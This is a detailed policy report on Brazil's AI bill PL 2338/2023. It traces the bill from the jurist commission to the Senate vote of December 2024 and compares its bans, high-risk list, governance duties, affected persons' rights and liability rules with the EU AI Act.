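# Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) and what it takes from the EU AI Act

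## From the jurist commission to the Senate vote of December 2024

PL 2338/2023 is a bill for a general Brazilian law on artificial intelligence ("PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, bill of law). A commission of jurists drafted it in 2022, Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. It has been before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, since March 2025 and had not become law as of early December 2026. Its drafters combined a risk scale with a list of rights for affected persons. Under the scale, the duties of firms and public bodies rise with the harm an AI system can do. Affected persons are anyone subject to a system's output or decision, whether or not they use the system. The scale closely resembles the one in the European Union's AI Act, and Brazilians have argued since the first draft about how much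 of the bill is European.

### The European model and the Brazilian precedent

*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes risk-based regulation as a way of calibrating legal obligations to the level of risk in a given context. A program that recommends songs would carry few duties or none, while one that screens job applicants would carry many, even if both used the same underlying software. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies the idea in four parts. It bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, if the provider manages risks, documents the system, makes human oversight possible and checks that it complies with the Act before sale. It imposes transparency duties on some other systems, so that people know when they are talking to a machine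 or looking at synthetic images. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which others build products, with heavier duties for those that pose systemic risk. Most remaining uses carry few new obligations.

A legal transplant is the adoption by one country of a rule or legal structure from another. Brazil had recently done this with data protection. Congress modelled the general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, largely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with similar legal grounds for processing data, similar rights for individuals and a supervisory authority, the ANPD. The LGPD's fines are lower, at up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infraction, whereas the GDPR allows up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The AI bill of 2023 contains the Brazilian figures, so some of what looks European in it had already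 passed through Brazilian law. ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, nevertheless calls the bill strongly inspired by the European initiative and cites it as a case of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of other countries to adopt EU rules.

Brazil's first serious attempt at an AI law, PL 21/2020 by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, set out foundations, principles and guidelines for AI and little else. The Chamber passed it in 2021. According to Zanatta and Rielli, much of the private sector wanted such a law. Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, told the Senate at public hearings that a federal law without specific rules for excessive and high risks would be ineffective. The critics prevailed in the Senate, which joined PL 21/2020 to two of its own bills on the subject in February 2022. Two weeks later Pacheco, then the Senate's president, appointed a commission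 to write a replacement for all three.

### The jurist commission

The commission consisted of eighteen jurists. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the draft. Data protection specialists were prominent. Danilo Doneda had helped draft the LGPD, Miriam Wimmer was a director of the ANPD, and Bruno Bioni co-directs Data Privacy Brasil. Zanatta and Rielli, whom this report uses as a source, also belong to Data Privacy Brasil, so they are assessing a text that their own organisation helped to write.

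Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, summarises the commission's work in the justification attached to the bill. The commission heard more than seventy experts in public hearings and at an international seminar, received 102 written submissions, and asked the Senate's legislative consultants to study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. The table of contents in the commission's final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), lists 31 countries. Eighteen are EU members, so any AI law the EU adopted would apply to them. The rest include the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Chile and Colombia. The study did not cover China or India because they are not OECD members.

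Five subgroups then drafted chapters on concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk categories, innovation, and supervision. At the closing meeting on 1 December 2022, Mendes described three pillars: rights for affected people at every level of risk, a gradation of risk, and governance duties for those who supply or operate AI systems (transcript in Senado Federal, *10ª*, 2022). She said the gradation of risk was a feature of all the regulatory proposals then under way. The members adopted the report unanimously, which she said they had hardly expected.

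In the memorandum that opens their final report, the jurists say little about the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which led to the AI Act. They credit "American and European" regulatory experience only for the section on algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of a system's risks to rights and of the measures taken against them). Elsewhere they insist that their proposal "is not and should not be a legal transplant" of foreign rules into a country with its own political, economic and social circumstances. They point to Brazil's structural inequalities, racism above all, and take their definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism.

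The draft's definitions make that denial hard to accept in full. The draft defines a supplier as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to place it on the market or put it into service under their own name or brand, for payment or free of charge. This follows the European Commission's 2021 definition of a "provider" almost clause by clause. The exemption for personal, non-professional use also comes from the Commission's text. The jurists did adapt the vocabulary. Mendes explained that they had avoided the word "user", which some foreign documents applied to the deployer, because Brazilians would take it to mean the consumer. The denial is more convincing for the anti-discrimination rules and the rights that apply at every risk level than for the risk scale and the basic terms. Pacheco's justification reuses whole paragraphs of the memorandum but omits the sentence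 about transplants.

### Five versions in the Senate committee

Pacheco introduced the jurists' draft under his own name in May 2023. The Senate then created a temporary committee on AI, which its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, dates to 15 August 2023 in his report. Gomes had suggested the jurist commission to Pacheco. He belongs to the Liberal Party, the main party opposing President Lula's government, so any text he put forward needed support from both sides. By February 2024 the committee was considering ten AI bills, with PL 2338/2023 as the base.

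Gomes circulated a preliminary text in April 2024 (ITS Rio dates it to May). The Senate's procedural record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), lists his formal reports on 7 and 18 June and a revision on 4 July. These texts incorporated one amendment in full on 7 June, 16 on 18 June and 21 by 4 July.

The largest change in those months was to supervision. The 2023 text required the government to designate one central authority to apply the law. Zanatta and Rielli report that the Senate replaced this with the SIA, a national system in which existing regulators, such as those for telecommunications, health products and banking, share supervision. Businesses in several industries had pressed for this because they did not want power concentrated in a new agency and preferred the regulators they already dealt with.

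A second addition, on general-purpose AI, followed a similar one in Europe. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Brazil's 2023 text mentioned general-purpose systems only in passing. EU legislators added rules for these models during their negotiations, and the Senate's versions added duties for general-purpose and generative systems with "systemic risk", a term the AI Act also uses.

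The committee did not vote on the July text. It held three days of hearings at the start of the month with banks, software firms, Google, trade unionists and digital rights groups. The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke for artists. On 9 July the committee postponed the vote at the request of Senator Marcos Rogério, of the Liberal Party. It held one more hearing in September, on self-regulation, at which the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and two organisations from Washington spoke.

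Gomes returned with a new version on 28 November. He listed its changes himself, in the transcript Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), and most of them lightened the load on companies:

- The preliminary assessment, in which a developer works out its own system's level of risk, became a voluntary good practice. The 2023 text had required it for every system.
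- Private, non-economic use and research before market release fell outside the law.
- The scale of a system's use no longer counted towards high risk. Senator Izalci Lucas had asked for this, and Gomes agreed that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so that the criterion could catch too many of them.
- Companies no longer had to appoint an officer responsible for AI.

The same version confirmed the ANPD as coordinator of the SIA and added incentives for data centres, which the committee's chairman, Carlos Viana, had proposed. Zanatta and Rielli report another change that Gomes did not list. At the CNI's request, Gomes removed protections for workers, including rules on mass layoffs. Data Privacy Brasil objected publicly that senators were diluting the bill. Gomes presented the result as a balance between protection and innovation, and it kept the risk scale and a chapter of rights.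 But a firm that does not have to assess its system beforehand has less reason to find out that the system is high-risk, and the regulator has one fewer document to check.

### The bargain of December 2024

By the first week of December two disputes remained, over copyright and over "information integrity". The November text defined information integrity, roughly, as the outcome of an information environment that supplies reliable, diverse and accurate information. One provision let regulators classify further uses of AI as high-risk if they threatened information integrity, the democratic process or political pluralism. Another required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to information integrity before putting a system on sale. A third, closely related provision placed AI systems run by internet applications on the high-risk list.

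Marcos Rogério wanted all of this out. On 5 December he told the committee that integrity is a relative concept and asked who would have the power to decide what is reliable (Senado Federal, *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). He feared a "ministry of truth". The debate was heated partly because the Supreme Court was then hearing a case on the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law of 2014, and senators on the right saw a risk that an AI law would regulate social networks by another route. Humberto Costa, of the governing Workers' Party, called the quarrel artificial. He said the passages had nothing to do with who spreads false news; if someone asks an AI system for an article, the system's producer should answer for whether the contents are true. That is a fair reading of the duty on developers, but a weaker defence of the criterion on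 democracy and pluralism, which gave regulators wide discretion, or of the entry on internet applications, which Gomes himself now called excessively generic.

Gomes gave the opposition most of what it wanted on this point. He removed internet applications from the high-risk list, along with the information integrity criterion and the article on generative AI. He also accepted a new Article 77 from Marcos Rogério, under which only a specific law may regulate the circulation of online content where this could affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. The bill still defined information integrity, but no longer contained the duty and the criterion that had given the definition legal effect.

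In return, the copyright chapter survived. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, read out a list of artists who supported it, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. Marcos Rogério said he agreed with its substance but would have preferred to put it in the copyright law. He did not press his amendment. Gomes also rejected some senators' request to close the list of high-risk uses. He argued that a fixed list would go out of date and favour companies whose risky uses were not on it. Instead, he offered to strengthen regulators' duty to give reasons when they add to the list. He then thanked an unlikely set of supporters: the banking federation, the São Paulo industry federation, private health providers, broadcasters and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. He said the CNI had "indicated convergence" with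 the text.

The committee approved the report on 5 December by a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without a roll call. Randolfe Rodrigues had said he would contest the Article 77 amendment and the deletions when the bill reached the floor, but the agreement held. On 10 December the Liberal Party, the Workers' Party and the centre-right Progressistas each had a request pending for a separate vote on an amendment. The Senate's record shows that all such requests were withdrawn before the decision. The floor vote was also symbolic, so there is no tally or list of who voted in favour, but four senators had their opposition recorded: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

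### Which house has the last word

The Senate sent the text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 under Article 65 of the Constitution, which governs how bills pass between the two houses. If the Chamber approves the bill unchanged, it goes to the president to sign or veto. If the Chamber rejects it, Congress shelves it. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate, which decides whether to accept the changes.

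Pacheco introduced the jurists' draft as a new bill in the Senate, so the Senate will have the final say on it. The jurists had written the draft as a substitute for three existing bills, including PL 21/2020, which began in the Chamber. Had the Senate passed it as an amendment to PL 21/2020, the Chamber would have had the final say. On 10 December the senators also shelved PL 21/2020 and six other bills, so the deputies received a text that had replaced their own. Any change they make to it must go back to the Senate. Gomes expected this and told the committee that its vote was a first step and that the bill would return.

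## What the bill forbids and what it treats as high risk, beside the AI Act

The text that reached the Chamber has eighty articles, and Articles 12 to 14 largely determine which of the others apply to a given AI system. Article 12 covers the preliminary assessment of a system's risk level. Article 13 lists the forbidden uses ("excessive risk"), and Article 14 lists the uses that carry extra duties ("high risk"). Most other uses carry only light duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm Campos Thomaz (2024) offers an English machine translation of the Senate text as revised on 19 December 2024. Many summaries still follow the 2023 text, which has different article numbers and lists.

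### A voluntary first step

Under Article 12 a developer, distributor or deployer "may" assess its system before selling or using it. Regulators treat the assessment as good practice when they set penalties, and they may give a firm that has done one priority if it later seeks a conformity assessment. A sectoral regulator can ask to see the assessment, or ask the firm to do one. The ANPD, as coordinator, can reclassify a system after hearing the firm.

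The Senate made the preliminary assessment optional late in the process but did not adjust the rest of the text. Article 12 still lets regulators waive the assessment, although most firms do not have to make one. Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to share their preliminary assessments with the regulator, and Article 23 requires public bodies to publish theirs. Only Article 29, on general-purpose and generative systems, clearly obliges a developer to carry one out. In a technical note of early 2026, CGI.br, Brazil's multi-stakeholder internet steering committee, calls the optional assessment a contradiction. The committee argues that risk-based regulation makes firms responsible for identifying their own risks, so it cannot also excuse them from doing so. It proposes a short compulsory check, with a simpler version for small firms.

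Like the Brazilian bill, the AI Act does not require every firm to file a risk assessment. But under Article 6, a provider that believes its system is harmless even though it falls within a listed high-risk use must document its reasons before sale. European regulators can therefore ask for a file on a borderline system, while in Brazil there may be no such file.

### The forbidden uses

| Practice | The bill, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 5 |
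|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Systems whose purpose is to induce behaviour that harms health, safety or other fundamental rights | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Any vulnerability | Vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | By public authorities | By public or private bodies |
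| Crime prediction | From personality, characteristics or past behaviour, for individuals or groups | Only where it rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Real-time biometric identification in public spaces | By anyone, with four exceptions | By or for law enforcement, with three exceptions |
| Child sexual abuse material | Systems whose purpose is to produce, spread or help create it | Banned since 2 December 2026, together with non-consensual intimate images |
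| Autonomous weapons | Banned, but the law exempts national defence | No rule |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images; inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | No specific ban | Banned |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | High risk | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

The first two bans, and those on crime prediction and child abuse material, apply to systems built "with the purpose of" doing the forbidden thing. The AI Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability also cover systems that have these effects unintentionally. In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies, the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede asks the Chamber to delete the phrase because intent is hard to prove. CGI.br gives the example of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which faced accusations in January 2026 of generating abusive images of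 women and children on a large scale. Nobody appears to have designed Grok for that, so the ban on child abuse material would not cover it.

The gap is narrower than the critics suggest, because Article 13 also requires developers to take measures against forbidden uses of their systems, and regulators can fine those who do not. The harsher minimum penalty, a fine plus a full or partial suspension of the company's activities, applies only to excessive-risk systems. CGI.br proposes letting regulators move a system into that class if its developer repeatedly fails to prevent forbidden uses.

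The bill included a ban on AI systems for child abuse material a year and a half before the EU amended the AI Act to add one. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the new EU bans. These are wider than the bill's ban because they also cover intimate images of identifiable adults and, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, apply to more than systems designed to produce such material. CGI.br wants Brazil to add a ban on sexual images made without consent, and cites research in which women were more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes.

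The bill bans autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. But Article 1 exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban covers only police forces, private security and other users outside national defence. The ban is still stricter than the preliminary text of 2024, whose weapons provisions Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) called surprisingly permissive. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes that defence systems should at least respect due process and the bill's principles.

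The bill lists crime prediction as both forbidden and high-risk. Article 13 forbids systems that use people's traits or past behaviour to assess their risk of offending. Article 14 classes systems that predict offences by profiling individuals as high-risk, and so permits them. The wording of both closely follows a single entry on the high-risk list in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Both also call individuals *pessoas singulares*, the usual term in the EU's Portuguese texts, where Brazilian statutes normally say *pessoas naturais*. EU legislators later drew a line between the two cases, banning predictions based solely on profiling and treating others as high-risk. The Senate text draws no such line, so a police force could cite whichever article suited it. CGI.br and the coalition both want prediction removed from Article 14.

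The bill's ban on social scoring likewise resembles the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which covered only public authorities, while the final Act also covers companies. The bill also bans only "universal" scores used in an illegitimate or disproportionate way, so a government agency would have considerable room to defend a narrower score.

For real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in a street, the bill starts from a broader ban and then makes broader exceptions. It covers a shopping centre or a stadium as well as the police, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act concerns law enforcement only. The exceptions are:

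- criminal investigations, if a judge authorises the use beforehand, there is reasonable evidence against someone, other means of proof are unavailable and the offence is not a minor one;
- searches for victims and missing persons, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical integrity;
- catching someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
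- recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants and restrictive measures ordered by a court.

The AI Act allows searches for particular victims and missing persons, responses to specific threats to life or threats of terrorism, and searches for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority for each use, with a short grace period in emergencies. The Brazilian exception for warrants has no threshold of seriousness, so it would cover a warrant for unpaid child support, a debt for which Brazilian courts can jail people.

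### The high-risk uses and how regulators can change them

Article 14 of the bill lists twelve high-risk uses, most of which have a counterpart in Annex III of the AI Act. Both lists include critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, emergency calls, the courts, policing, border control and emotion recognition. The bill adds autonomous vehicles and medical applications by name. The EU deals with these mainly through its product legislation, so medical software can be high-risk there without appearing in Annex III.

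The Brazilian entries have more conditions than those in the AI Act. A control system for a power grid counts as high risk only if it poses a significant risk of harming people's physical integrity and of causing an "illicit or abusive" interruption of essential services, and if it is decisive for the outcome. Part of this wording also appears in an amendment published by the Senado Federal, which was justified on the grounds that the law should regulate applications according to the probability and severity of harm. It is hard to see what "illicit" adds here, since a power cut caused by an honest mistake is just as dangerous.

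Credit scoring is the clearest omission. Annex III lists systems that assess creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The bill lists neither. The 2023 text did include credit scoring, and the coalition asks the Chamber to restore it because a biased score can deny people credit and the opportunities that depend on it. A regulator could try to cover credit scoring under Article 14's entry on "essential" private services, but a bank could reasonably object that the Senate had removed it deliberately.

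The bill's high-risk list also leaves out the algorithms that recommend and moderate posts on social media. Annex III does not list these as such either, but the EU regulates large platforms under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The coalition wants recommendation systems designed to maximise engagement back on the bill's list where they pose significant risks to free expression and other rights. Regulators could not easily add them later, because Article 77 of the bill, which CGI.br would delete, leaves such systems to a separate law.

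Under Article 15, the SIA can add other uses to the high-risk list if they meet at least one of ten criteria, including discriminatory potential, irreversible harm and effects on children. Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis first, and regulators must provide a transition period for new obligations. Sectoral regulators can also specify which applications within the twelve listed uses do not count as high-risk. The European Commission can also add high-risk uses under Article 7 of the AI Act, but only within the eight areas that Annex III already covers.

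These procedures apply only to the high-risk category. The coalition describes the list of forbidden uses as open to additions too, but Articles 15 and 16 give no regulator the power to add to it. As in the EU, a new ban would require new legislation.

### Product safety in Europe, governance duties in Brazil

The AI Act regulates high-risk systems much as EU law regulates lifts and toys. A system must pass a conformity assessment before it can be sold. Providers do the assessment themselves for most Annex III uses, but some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside body. A provider that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and can sell the system throughout the EU.

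The bill has no CE mark and no general requirement of certification before sale. Article 34 allows regulators to accredit assessment bodies and recognise assessments made abroad, which could spare European suppliers from repeating some of them. The bill relies mainly on continuing duties, closer to data protection law than to product safety. Developers must keep records of their governance measures, log how the system operates, test its security and act against discriminatory bias. Deployers must document the system's life cycle, its tests and the degree of human supervision, and check its results for errors and discrimination. Article 18 qualifies these duties with "reasonable efforts", and many details await regulation. Companies would therefore have more freedom in how they comply than under the AI Act, but less certainty about whether they have done enough.

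The bill's human oversight requirement is weaker than the AI Act's. Article 8 of the bill requires that supervisors be able to understand the system and intervene, unless supervision is demonstrably impossible or takes disproportionate effort, in which case the firm must find an effective alternative. The AI Act requires providers to design oversight into every high-risk system and has no equivalent exemption for disproportionate effort.

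The bill's rules on impact assessments go further than the AI Act's. Articles 25 to 28 require an algorithmic impact assessment for every high-risk system before it reaches the market, with updates throughout the system's life. The conclusions must be made public, subject to trade secrets. The nearest European equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act, which is required mainly of public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. European providers must also manage risks to fundamental rights, but they do not have to publish their analysis.

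The bill and the AI Act divide the duties for general-purpose and generative systems differently. The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, including adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when the total computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

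Under the bill, every developer of such a system must assess its risks, but the main duties, in Article 30, apply only to systems that pose systemic risk. Developers of those systems must test them, document the risks they could not remove, use lawfully collected data, summarise the training data and reduce energy use. Open-source release does not exempt them. The bill defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights, and sets no computing threshold. The definition will not go out of date as training methods change, but a developer cannot tell from it whether its model qualifies.

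The bans and the rules for these systems would take effect 180 days after publication and most other duties after two years.

### A firm that screens job applicants

Suppose a supermarket group buys a program and uses it to hire staff in São Paulo and Lisbon. The program ranks applicants by their CVs, and recruiters read only the top fifth. The group has gross revenue of R$4 billion in Brazil, excluding taxes, and a worldwide turnover of €2 billion.

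Both the bill (Article 14(III)) and the AI Act (Annex III, point 4) treat this as a high-risk use. Both also exempt systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The group could not rely on that exemption in Lisbon, because the AI Act does not extend it to Annex III systems that profile individuals. In São Paulo, the group would have to show that the program does not influence the decision, and it would have no realistic chance of doing so if nobody reads the other CVs.

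In Lisbon, the software's supplier is responsible for most of the technical work. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the group must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the program, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform applicants. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. As an ordinary private employer, it does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

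The group may skip the preliminary assessment in São Paulo. It must document how it uses the program and how far humans supervise it, check the rankings for discrimination, reduce any bias it finds, explain to applicants how to exercise their rights, and report serious incidents. It is less clear whether the group must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. Article 25 requires one from the developer or deployer that puts a system "into circulation on the market", and the group only uses a system that somebody else sold. But Article 18 applies the same condition to the deployer's governance duties, and a literal reading would excuse nearly every deployer from them. A regulator would probably reject that reading, but the Chamber could settle the matter with a short amendment.

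The maximum fines differ widely:

- **Brazil, Article 50(II):** 2% of R$4 billion is R$80 million, but the limit is R$50 million per violation, so the maximum is R$50 million. The limit takes effect once Brazilian revenue passes R$2.5 billion.
- **EU, Article 99(4):** the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. 3% of €2 billion is €60 million.

At six reais to the euro, the maximum Brazilian fine is about €8 million, roughly a seventh of the European one. The regulator's power to suspend the program may worry the group more than the fine.

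If the supplier adds a feature that scores applicants' emotions in video interviews, the system remains high-risk in Brazil but becomes a prohibited practice in the EU, because the European Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace. The maximum EU fine then rises to 7% of the supplier's turnover, or €140 million, under Article 99(3).

### Too many gaps, or too rigid

Rights groups object most strongly to the biometric exceptions. CGI.br cites a December 2025 count of 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security, potentially watching 87 million people. It argues that the exceptions cannot work as exceptions, because a camera can catch someone in the act only if it is already scanning everyone who passes, and if a judge authorises live recognition after a crime, it is too late to capture the crime. It adds that officials in Buenos Aires used a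 system meant to find about 40,000 fugitives to obtain personal data on some 10 million people.

Supporters of the exceptions can answer that Article 13 requires strict necessity, judicial control and human review of every match. But those safeguards apply after a match, and the objection is to scanning everyone else. The critics' argument that the excepted uses are unregulated because Article 14 does not list them is weaker, since Article 23 requires public authorities to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before using biometric identification.

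The coalition wants a ban without exceptions, but its proposed wording applies only to public security and would leave out the shopping centres and stadiums that the Senate text covers. CGI.br would remove the exceptions from Article 13 but let regulators create narrow ones later, under specific legislation.

Companies complain of the opposite problem. In *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, a presentation to senators on an earlier draft, the lawyer Patricia Peck warned that loosely worded bans and possible reclassification create uncertainty for long-term investments. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an industry-backed think tank, wants high-risk status to be a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a listed use would count as high-risk until the company showed that its particular system was not.

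The bill already gives the think tank part of what it wants. Article 16 lets a developer or deployer petition the sectoral regulator, with its preliminary assessment attached, to argue that a system is not high-risk. It sets no deadline for an answer and does not say whether the duties apply in the meantime. The AI Act is closer to the think tank's proposal because it lets the provider decide for itself and document why, unless the system profiles people. Although rights groups have reason to fear that companies would rebut the presumption too easily, a company can do so only with a written assessment of its own system, which the coalition and CGI.br want to make compulsory.

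## Rights of affected persons, liability and copyright

Chapter II of the bill, on the rights of affected persons, takes little from the AI Act. Its European sources are in data protection law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave affected people no rights of their own, and the European Parliament added a right to an explanation only in June 2023, six months after the Brazilian jurists finished their draft.

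### Rights at every level of risk

Article 5 gives anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk level, the right to be told that they are interacting with AI, the right to privacy and data protection, and the right to have unlawful or abusive discriminatory bias corrected. The notice must be free, easy to understand and marked with standard icons. The only exception is for systems used solely for cybersecurity or cyberdefence. Systems aimed at vulnerable groups must also use language suited to their users' age and cognitive capacity. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants this rule to cover every system that affects such groups, since a product can harm children even if it was not made for them.

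The data protection right mostly refers back to the LGPD, which Data Privacy Brasil considers inadequate for AI training. It cites X, LinkedIn and Meta, which began training on their users' data by default on the basis of "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. Under Article 18 of the LGPD, people can object to such processing only if it breaches the law. Data Privacy Brasil therefore proposes a right to object to any use of one's personal data for AI training. This would go further than the GDPR, which lets a company override an objection if it shows compelling grounds.

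### Explanation, contest and human review

Article 6 also gives people affected by high-risk systems the right to an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction, the right to contest it and request a review, and the right to have a human review the decision. Article 17 makes developers, distributors and deployers responsible for respecting people's rights but does not specify which of them must answer a request. Article 10 leaves that to guidelines from the ANPD.

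The 2023 text gave companies fifteen days, renewable once, to explain a decision. The Senate text requires an answer within a "reasonable" time and lets the ANPD set deadlines, with simpler procedures for small firms. Zanatta and Rielli point out that companies can also withhold trade secrets from an explanation, and that all three rights depend on the state of the art in technology. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would delete the state-of-the-art condition, arguing that nobody should deploy a high-risk system that its makers cannot explain. Business-minded senators wanted more limits, but Gomes writes in *Complementação de Voto* that he rejected an amendment that would also have made the rights subject to good faith, technical feasibility and usefulness.

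The Senate also narrowed who can use these rights. The original text, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), let people contest any AI decision that had legal effects or significantly affected their interests, a test that closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the Senate text, the rights depend on the system's category instead. Since credit scoring is no longer on the high-risk list, someone refused a loan may have no claim under Article 6, although the refusal could matter more to them than many decisions that are covered. The coalition proposes extending the rights to any system shown to cause danger or harm.

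| | LGPD, Article 20 | The bill, Article 6 | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests | Output of high-risk systems | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on most Annex III systems, with similar effects that the person considers harmful |
| Explanation | Criteria and procedures | The decision, recommendation or prediction | The logic involved (Article 15) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
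| Right to contest | Review on request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human review | No | Yes, subject to context, risk and technology | Yes | No |
| Time limit | None in Article 20 | "Reasonable", with details left to the ANPD | One month, extendable by two | None |

The GDPR also prohibits companies from taking such decisions by machine alone unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The LGPD has no such prohibition, and its right to review does not guarantee a human reviewer. The version that Congress passed in 2018 guaranteed one, but a presidential decree with the force of law removed the guarantee that December. Congress restored a version of it in 2019, but President Bolsonaro vetoed it. For high-risk systems, the bill would bring back the right to human review, which Brazilians lost before the LGPD took effect.

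### The rejected applicant

Suppose the supermarket group's program ranks a São Paulo applicant too low for a recruiter to open her CV. Under the LGPD she can ask the group for its criteria and for a review, but the group may conduct the review by running the program again. It may also argue that the decision was not solely automated because recruiters chose the final shortlist.

Neither point would help the group under the bill. She could ask the group why the program ranked her low, and the supplier would have to give the group the information it needed to answer. A useful explanation might be that the program had marked her down for a two-year gap in employment. She could then insist that a person read her CV. These rights would not entitle her to an interview, and without a fixed deadline the group might fill the job before the review took place.

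If the group refused, she could complain to the regulator, probably the ANPD, which covers activities that have no sectoral regulator. Article 11 also lets her go to court, alone or as part of a collective action. Two senators tried to remove or limit these routes, according to a 2024 committee report published by the Senado Federal, but the article survived.

An applicant in Lisbon would have a good claim under the GDPR. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A ranking that determines which CVs are read looks much the same. The applicant could demand human intervention, explain her view and contest the result, and the group would normally have a month to respond. Article 86 of the AI Act would also entitle her to an explanation from the group.

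If a recruiter had read both CVs but given weight to the low rankings, the Brazilian applicant would be better protected than the one in Lisbon. Article 22 of the GDPR might no longer apply in Lisbon, which would leave that applicant with an explanation but no right to a review. The applicant in São Paulo would keep all three rights, because Article 6 of the bill does not require the decision to be solely automated.

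### What workers lost

The same rights would protect people already in work, since the high-risk list includes promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation. But these are individual rights that a worker can use only after the system has produced a result. In November 2024, Gomes removed the collective protections at the CNI's request. Zanatta and Rielli report that workers lost both the rules on mass layoffs and the right to take part in algorithmic impact assessments. The industry bodies CNI and Fiesp had opposed special rules for workers, while the union federation CUT and Fenadados, which represents data-processing workers, had supported them.

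Article 58 now only directs regulators and the Ministry of Labour to write guidelines on reducing job displacement, improving workplace safety, valuing collective bargaining and training workers. In December two senators from the Workers' Party tried to add human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary penalties. Marcos Rogério tried to delete even the guidelines, which he considered bureaucratic. Gomes rejected both proposals and described the article as a minimum that would let the government develop the policy further. EU law is stricter in one industry, platform work, where the 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker.

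### Who pays for the damage

The jurists wrote new liability rules into Article 27 of the 2023 text. The article made suppliers and operators of high-risk and excessive-risk systems strictly liable, so a victim had to prove the damage and its cause but not fault. Each company was liable for its own share of the damage. For all other systems, the text presumed fault and required the company to disprove it.

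The Senate mostly replaced these rules with references to existing law. Article 35 leaves consumer cases to the Consumer Defence Code, which makes suppliers strictly and jointly liable for defective products and services. Article 36 leaves other cases to the Civil Code, under which a victim normally has to prove fault, although a judge can apply strict liability to activities that are inherently risky for others. When choosing the regime, the judge must consider the system's autonomy, its level of risk and the kind of parties involved.

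Idec, a consumer institute, argues for strict and joint liability. Joint liability would let a victim claim the full amount from any company in the chain and leave the companies to divide the cost. Even the 2023 text did not allow this. Joint liability would help most where an outsider cannot tell whether the developer's model or the deployer's settings caused the harm. Consumers would gain relatively little, because the Code already gives them this right. The rejected applicant would gain more, because she bought nothing from the group.

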